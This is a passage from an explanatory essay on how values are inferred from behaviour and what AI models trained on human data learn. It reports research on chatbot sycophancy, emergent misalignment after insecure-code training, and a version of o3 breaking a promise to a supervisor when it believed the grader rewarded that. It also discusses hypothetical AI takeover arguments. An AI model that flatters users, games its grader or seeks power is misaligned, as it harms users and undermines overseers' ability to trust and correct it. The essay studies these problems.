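Private choices would improve the estimates, and so would choices that people make after learning the facts. In the experiment with the hidden payments, the fair option cost the chooser $1 and gave the other person $4 more, so someone should choose it if her β is at least 0.2. Most students chose it when the payments were in view but not when they were hidden, so a program would put the typical student's β above 0.2 in one version and below it in the other, unless it allowed for what she knew. Knowing that she could have looked is also useful, because it shows how far she will go to find out how her choice affects the other person.

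A third kind of evidence is what recipients say they want. Ruth's formula includes the other person's payoff, but she acts on what she believes that payoff to be. Suppose a man won't spend $2 worth of his time helping a neighbour who would gladly have paid $5 for the help. If he knew how much she valued it, his β is below 0.29. If he thought it was worth only $1 to her, we can say only that his β is below 0.67, and he may care quite a lot but have expected to be in the way. If the neighbour then tells him she would love some help, we can learn much more about how much he cares from what he does next than from his first choice. Similarly, if a niece admits to her aunt that she never wears scarves, the aunt's next gift is better evidence of how much she cares than the scarves were.

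Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this evidence, because choices in private, choices after learning the facts and responses to correction are all behaviour. But inferring values from them requires only fairly modest assumptions, such as that people don't become incompetent when they are alone and that those who learn a fact usually take it into account.

### What people do, what they say and what they endorse

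Even a program that could explain everything a person did would have to decide what to learn from those actions. Suppose a man gives $20 whenever a fundraiser comes to the door, throws away every appeal that comes by post, and says in a survey that people ought to give away a tenth of their income. He wants a computer assistant to handle his donations. If the assistant copies what he does at the door, it may repeat gifts he made only because he hates saying no. If it copies what he does with his post, it will give nothing. If it follows his survey answer, it could give far more than he ever has.

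Unlike actions, statements can cover things people have never had a chance to do. But people say many things because of who is listening. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Many people had privately disliked their governments for years while publicly supporting them, so few of them knew how many others felt the same. A program trained on their public statements would have inferred that they were content.

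People misstate their preferences just as often when nobody is in danger. They say they don't mind where they eat when they would much rather have noodles. They are especially likely to hide wishes that sound selfish, and this can make the record of a whole group useless. If five friends each say they want whatever the others want, their combined answers don't show where any of them would like to eat. A machine that took such answers literally might conclude that people want very little for themselves. It would then serve them badly, because what they want for themselves is a large part of what is good for them.

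The remaining possibility is to learn what people endorse once they know the relevant facts. The assistant could show the man all three records and ask which he would like it to follow. He might say that he resented every gift he made at the door, or that he was grateful for the push. The assistant would then know which of his choices to treat as mistakes, which it couldn't learn from the choices alone. What people would endorse when informed seems the best target, and what they do and say is evidence about it. This also fits how we treat our friends, whom we don't usually hold to remarks they made under pressure or choices they made by mistake.

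But what people endorse isn't fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other research has found that changing the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. Whoever presents the facts can therefore influence what people endorse. If the machine presents them, it can help create the approval it is supposed to earn, which was also the problem with advising a much less clever brother.

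### People as judges of machines

Engineers who train chatbots rarely have evidence of informed endorsement. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, then train the system to produce answers that people would rate highly. These ratings record what someone picked quickly and with limited knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when such answers make them less sceptical and too reliant on the machine. Many would presumably not endorse that preference if they saw its effects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when a task is hard to judge, human approval doesn't indicate that an answer is correct.

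Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the quality of human judgement has had far too little attention, given that every stage of training depends on it. They list five bottlenecks:

- biased judgement that varies with the context
- values that differ between people and that people dispute
- limited attention, and a limit to how much anyone can check
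- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify the work

These need different remedies. More time or better tools might help a tired rater, and a specialist could check work that an ordinary rater can't. But when two people want different things, neither is necessarily mistaken, and treating their disagreement as noise produces an average that may describe nobody. Bruhin and colleagues found this when they estimated a single set of weights for all their students. The average student put a positive weight on the other person's money, whether she was ahead or behind. Someone with those weights would never pay to reduce the other person's money, but in some situations up to a fifth of the real students did.

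AISI has also published *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions about how to get better judgements. They include whether it would help to give more weight to more confident raters, combine several people's ratings, let raters discuss their views first, or give them more time. The experiment with the couples suggests caution about weighting by confidence, which would have done little to favour the people who had asked their partners over those who had only imagined the answers. The proposal does allow for giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, but someone would first have to check their answers against the truth.

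### Learning the rules instead

All these methods start from individuals. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is a mistake. According to the talk, societies have always had to get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. They have done this by working out which behaviour is acceptable, through laws, customs and argument, and getting people to act accordingly, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. The talk therefore proposes building machines that can recognize and follow a community's norms, training them to give justifications that stand up in debate, and having juries of ordinary people oversee what they do.

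Much of the evidence about human kindness fits this argument. Students were willing to take money that a stranger had received by luck, but not money that the stranger had earned. Ottoman princes became safer when the rules of succession changed, though there is no sign that sultans had come to care more about their brothers. A model based only on how much people care about each other would not have predicted either result.

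But people are less self-interested than this account suggests, and norms can be bad. For a long time, the norm in Sweden was that good parents hit their children. A machine that had learned this norm accurately would have classified hitting children as good parenting. Adults changed the norm partly by looking at how being hit affected children.

Norms also leave out most of what matters to particular people. The rule that everyone drives on the left is evidence that people want to avoid crashing, but it doesn't show where any of them wants to go. A woman can learn from the law that she may not rob her brother, but not that he would like some company and a cup of tea. Rules exist largely so that people who want different things can live together without having to explain themselves. To help someone, and not just stay out of her way, a machine has to find out what she wants.

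Learning norms from behaviour runs into the same difficulty as learning values. People may follow a rule because they believe in it or because they think everyone else does, and their public behaviour looks the same either way. A jury could help, since its members hear the facts and the arguments on both sides before they decide, so their verdicts are closer to informed endorsement than quick ratings are. But jurors can also fear what the others will think of them, so it would be wise to have them write down their verdicts privately before any of them speaks.

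## What AI systems trained on human data have learned

Today's chatbots have learned from most of the evidence people leave behind about human values. The language model inside a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, which is full of people being kind, pretending to be kind and arguing about what kindness is. Its makers then train it to give answers that human raters prefer. In recent years they have added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

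A model might pick up some of people's concern for each other by imitating them. Training on ratings and grades might also teach it to pursue approval. Concern and approval-seeking would look the same most of the time, because people usually approve of being helped.

Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything, including sympathy. But Frank found out that Suzie wanted the concert without access to her feelings, and researchers can study a model in the same way. They can separate two things it might be aiming at and see which one its behaviour follows, though few studies do this.

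### Sharing money it can't spend

In *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had OpenAI's chatbots play economic games that tens of thousands of people had played. Where the chatbots' choices differed from the typical person's, they tended to be more generous. Overall, the chatbots acted as if they cared equally about their own payoff and the other player's. In Ruth's formula that is a β of 0.5, slightly above the 0.46 of the most altruistic students in Zurich.

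But a chatbot loses nothing when it "gives away" $50, so we can't infer a β from its choice as we can from Ruth's. The chatbot may only be writing what a decent person would write.

The answers also depend heavily on the instructions. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes in wording can significantly change a model's decisions, and proposes testing each model with many neutral rewordings. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this sensitivity by asking a model to divide $100 under two prompts that differ only in whether they call it a generous or a selfish decision maker. A model that can play either role has learned what generosity looks like, but this doesn't tell us how it will behave without an assigned role.

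Models also reproduce some effects of mood. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced sadness in language models and had them divide sums of $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more when "sad" than when neutral, as people do, while the results for other models were less consistent. The reasoning models had evidently learned how sadness affects giving, but this doesn't show that they felt sad, since a novelist can write a sad character while feeling cheerful.

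People also expect these systems to be generous. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people rated an equal split of money as more appropriate than other divisions, whether a person or a language model made it. Training a model on people's ratings would therefore favor equal splits whether or not the model had learned anything like concern.

### Telling people what they like to hear

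Sycophancy, as researchers use the term, means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 leading models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

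The researchers also tested how flattery from a chatbot affects users, in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

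Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday. A friend who cared about him might ask whether she had been ill. A flattering chatbot would tell him that his feelings are valid and that he deserves better. He would give it a high rating, and his sister would have no chance to rate it.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the new model was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

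These results show that training on approval can produce behaviour that wins approval but harms the user. They don't show that the model was pursuing approval as a goal. It could have learned many flattering habits, much as someone may hold the door without any aim in mind. If the model came to believe that its raters disliked flattery, it would stop flattering them if it was pursuing approval, but carry on if it had only learned habits.

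### Bad code and bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

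They also trained a copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly harmful. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what writing it implied about the assistant. The first model had apparently learned to act like a character who would sabotage a customer's program.

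Training can also spread good behaviour in this way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to redirection. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three. When all these conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming.

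The model's behavior also worsened less when the researchers tried to corrupt it, for example by training it to give unsafe medical advice. So the earlier training seems to have changed something fairly general.

"Malicious" and "kind" are useful summaries of how the models in the first and second studies behave, and the control with the security class is good evidence that training can pick up the apparent intention behind an act. But in the OpenAI study, graders used written criteria to reward good behaviour, and most of the tests also score answers against somebody's idea of a good one. A model that had only become better at working out what graders reward would also have improved on many of these tests.

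### Siding with the grader

Researchers can only tell these two kinds of model apart by making a model believe that its grader and the people it is working for want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training.

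One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. To measure how reward-seeking a model was, researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, in which the grader and another authority had opposite preferences. They used documents because models often recognize a direct statement of what the grader wants as a test. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the two copies' behaviour differed in the grader's favour, the more reward-seeking the researchers considered the model.

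We can't run this test on the sister who drove her brother to the hospital. We would have to make two copies of her, convince one that their mother admires devotion and the other that their mother despises it, and see whether each one still drives him.

Some of the preferences concerned trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. The most telling test involved a promise. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

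| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | Believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

Whether the later version kept its promise depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. Without any of the documents, it broke the promise nearly as often as in the first column. In 14 sets of coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders also rose during training, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

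Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of another model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured. An earlier method that described only one authority's preference had failed. When the researchers told the copy trained to please OpenAI's leaders about a fictional European law on coding style, it concluded that the leaders must support the law and obeyed it.

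This is much better evidence about motive than a generous answer in a dictator game, because the model's behavior depended on what it believed about the grader. But it doesn't show whether the model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Either way, it would do what it thought the grader rewarded as long as a grader was there. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version OpenAI released.

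*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to say why, but the result suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

#### Why varied training might favour it

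In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. They argue that these measurements give people a shared way to test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject. For example, the earlier essay *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

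Some rough arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they are spread over 10 kinds of task, it has 1,000 attempts at each and can learn the tricks of every one. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has only 10 attempts at each, too few to learn most of the tricks. But working out what a grader wants may help with every task, so the model can still learn that skill from all 10,000 attempts.

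*Physics of RL* explores the idea with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, the less inclined a system was to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be before reward-seeking took over. This result assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average, and that the skill carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

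Concern for a person, which means trying to find out what they want and then doing it, could also work on a great many tasks. If graders always rewarded it, training would not favour reward-seeking over it. But graders make mistakes on some tasks, and on those a reward-seeker scores higher than a model that does what the person wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. It says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, and suggests that some training techniques can help well-meant motives score almost as well.

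### How exact do learned values have to be?

If a model has learned a mixture of concern, habit and a tendency to please graders, its values are certainly not an exact copy of anyone's. That might or might not be a disaster in a much more powerful system, which is the question Turner raised about his brother.

#### Near misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a machine may want something that went along with good behaviour during training, and later find a better way to get it. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy. When people became clever enough, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has practically no calories.

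*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users. Even if Mink ended up wanting exactly that, a superintelligent Mink might keep people drugged and breed them to be easily delighted. If its preference were slightly different, it might get more of what it wanted from artificial conversation partners and have no use for people. In either case, users today would see only a charming chatbot.

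The flattery studies make the first step of this argument more believable, because they show that training can produce behaviour that is close to what was intended but worse for people. They provide no evidence about the last step, which concerns a system with power that no existing model has.

#### Faces

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied to earlier versions of this argument in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so human values are better thought of as a region than a point. She argued that if a machine's values fell inside that region, the result should be no worse on average than leaving the future to other people.

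She also doubted that learned values would be far from human values, and compared them with faces. A face is intricate and a small mistake can ruin it, yet programs trained on photographs produce realistic faces without anyone writing rules for features such as the nose.

The comparison is good as far as learning goes, but these programs are asked to produce a typical face, not the most face-like picture possible. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for pictures that an image-recognition program would score as highly as possible. Some of the pictures they found looked like television static, yet the program classified them as a cheetah or some other animal with more than 99% confidence. The program had learned to recognize cheetahs well enough to sort photographs, but searching for the highest scores turned up pictures it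 got wrong.

So Grace's example supports Turner's idea that a carer can avoid trouble by not searching for the highest-scoring plan, but it is less reassuring about a machine that does search for that plan.

#### Safe instructions instead of perfect values

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He also agrees that present methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. But he thinks engineers only need to build machines that follow instructions without seizing power or resisting correction, and that this leaves more room for error than building a machine to which people could safely hand over the future.

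Carlsmith wants an AI to reject certain actions, whatever it thinks of their results. In his framework, an AI's readiness to take over depends on how content it is with what it can get by permitted means, how much it dislikes the actions a takeover would involve, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it would gain. An AI with strange goals might still be safe if it had little ambition and a strong aversion to the actions needed to take over.

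He also thinks pessimists count every case of bad behaviour by a chatbot and ignore the many cases in which chatbots behave well in new situations. That complaint is fair, but the o3 results make the good behaviour less reassuring, because a model that seeks reward would also behave well when it might be graded.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient machine is a better target for now, but expect attempts to build one to fail. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, concedes that a machine with a long-term goal that won't take a forbidden action may find a permitted one with nearly the same effect. He also concedes that strange motives make a machine's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and that engineers may have to get this right the first time it matters. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people,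 and wants any period of doing so to be short.

#### Machines without pride

Byrnes thinks people disagree about this partly because they can't imagine a mind that doesn't care what others think of it. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* traces much of what seems natural in human kindness to Approval Reward, the pleasure people take in real or imagined approval. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said that normal people trying to help some creatures will think they should try another way if the creatures really dislike how they are doing it. Byrnes agrees and attributes this reaction to Approval Reward.

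Byrnes doubts that a machine that learned only from ordinary rewards would develop the same thing. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following the rules, he expects it would develop something like a desire to be *noticed* following them, with no pride in following them when nobody is there. A programmer would have to build in Approval Reward deliberately, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

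Language models are a different case, because they learned so much by imitating people who have Approval Reward. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had it too. He leaves open whether that behaviour would last in more powerful models, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

Models such as o3 belong to both of his categories, because their makers trained them first on human text and then on rewards. The later version of o3 resembled his robot more than the earlier version did, keeping its promise when it thought the grader valued honesty and usually breaking it otherwise. That fits his prediction, but he would need to explain why Olmo 3 didn't change in the same way.

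### What a missing value costs

Two mathematical results help show when an imperfect copy of someone's values is dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves the more worrying one. In its model, a person cares about several things, resources are limited, and a machine's goal includes only some of what the person cares about. The machine keeps taking resources from the things left out to get more of the things in its goal. Under certain conditions, this leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

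Suppose a machine divides ten hours of a student's day between study and something else, and its goal mentions only study. If the something else is sleep, going entirely without it is disastrous, and we might write her well-being as ln(study) + ln(sleep). If it is television, she can do without, and √study + √television might be more realistic. The results are very different:

| Hours of study | Hours of the other thing | Well-being if it is sleep | Well-being if it is television |
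|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 | 3.2 |

The sleep column falls without limit as the last minutes disappear, while the television column never falls below about 3.2. So leaving something out is catastrophic only if the machine can keep trading it away and there is no limit to how much its loss can hurt. Turner would manage if his brother forgot that he likes jazz, but if his brother forgot that he needs to make his own decisions, more help could make things much worse.

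El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure that, like the raffle winner's estimates, leaves nothing out but contains random errors. They found that the effect of selecting ever higher scores on the measure depends on how common very large errors are.

In one of their examples, the options' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the measure used to choose among them has a correlation above 0.9999 with those values. If the measure's errors follow an exponential distribution, large errors become rare fast enough that the average true value of the chosen options levels off at about 0.99, and selecting harder neither helps nor hurts. If the errors follow a power law, huge errors are less rare, and the average rises at first and then falls sharply towards 0.5, the average from picking at random. The correlation across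 all the options is the same in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell which case they face.

Both examples assume that errors are unrelated to true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the errors vary most for the worst options. In that case, the average true value of the chosen options can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero everywhere. The static that was classified as a cheetah is a hint that learned measures may sometimes have errors like these.

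The results therefore don't support a general claim that near misses are fatal or that they are harmless. The outcome depends on what the copy leaves out and where its largest errors lie, and nobody has measured either for a machine with the powers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Which protections carry over from human care

People care for each other tolerably well even though they understand each other poorly, partly because the person being cared for can object. This protection carries over to current chatbots better than one might expect. People who would never tell an aunt that they dislike her scarves will tell a chatbot that its answer is useless, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the outcome can be much better if the person can keep revising the machine's goal as it works, much as people correct a relative who has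 misunderstood what they want.

But users complain only about what they notice. The flattering chatbot made people more stubborn, but they liked its answers, so they had no reason to object. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that corrigibility, which includes staying open to redirection, was still a relative weakness of recent models.

Limits on power carry over to AI systems only as long as people maintain them. A sister can't take over the world however much she loves her brother, and nobody had to arrange this. But a company has to decide what its AI system may do without permission, and be able to switch it off or retrain it. If the system became able to prevent that, its makers would be in the position of the daughter of the all-powerful king.

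The benefit of having many carers transfers least well to AI systems. A child with a strict father may have an easygoing grandmother and an observant teacher, and their mistakes partly cancel out. If five advisers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But five copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then asking five is no better than asking one. Models from different companies should help more, but they learn from much the same writing and similar kinds of ratings, so their mistakes are probably not independent either.
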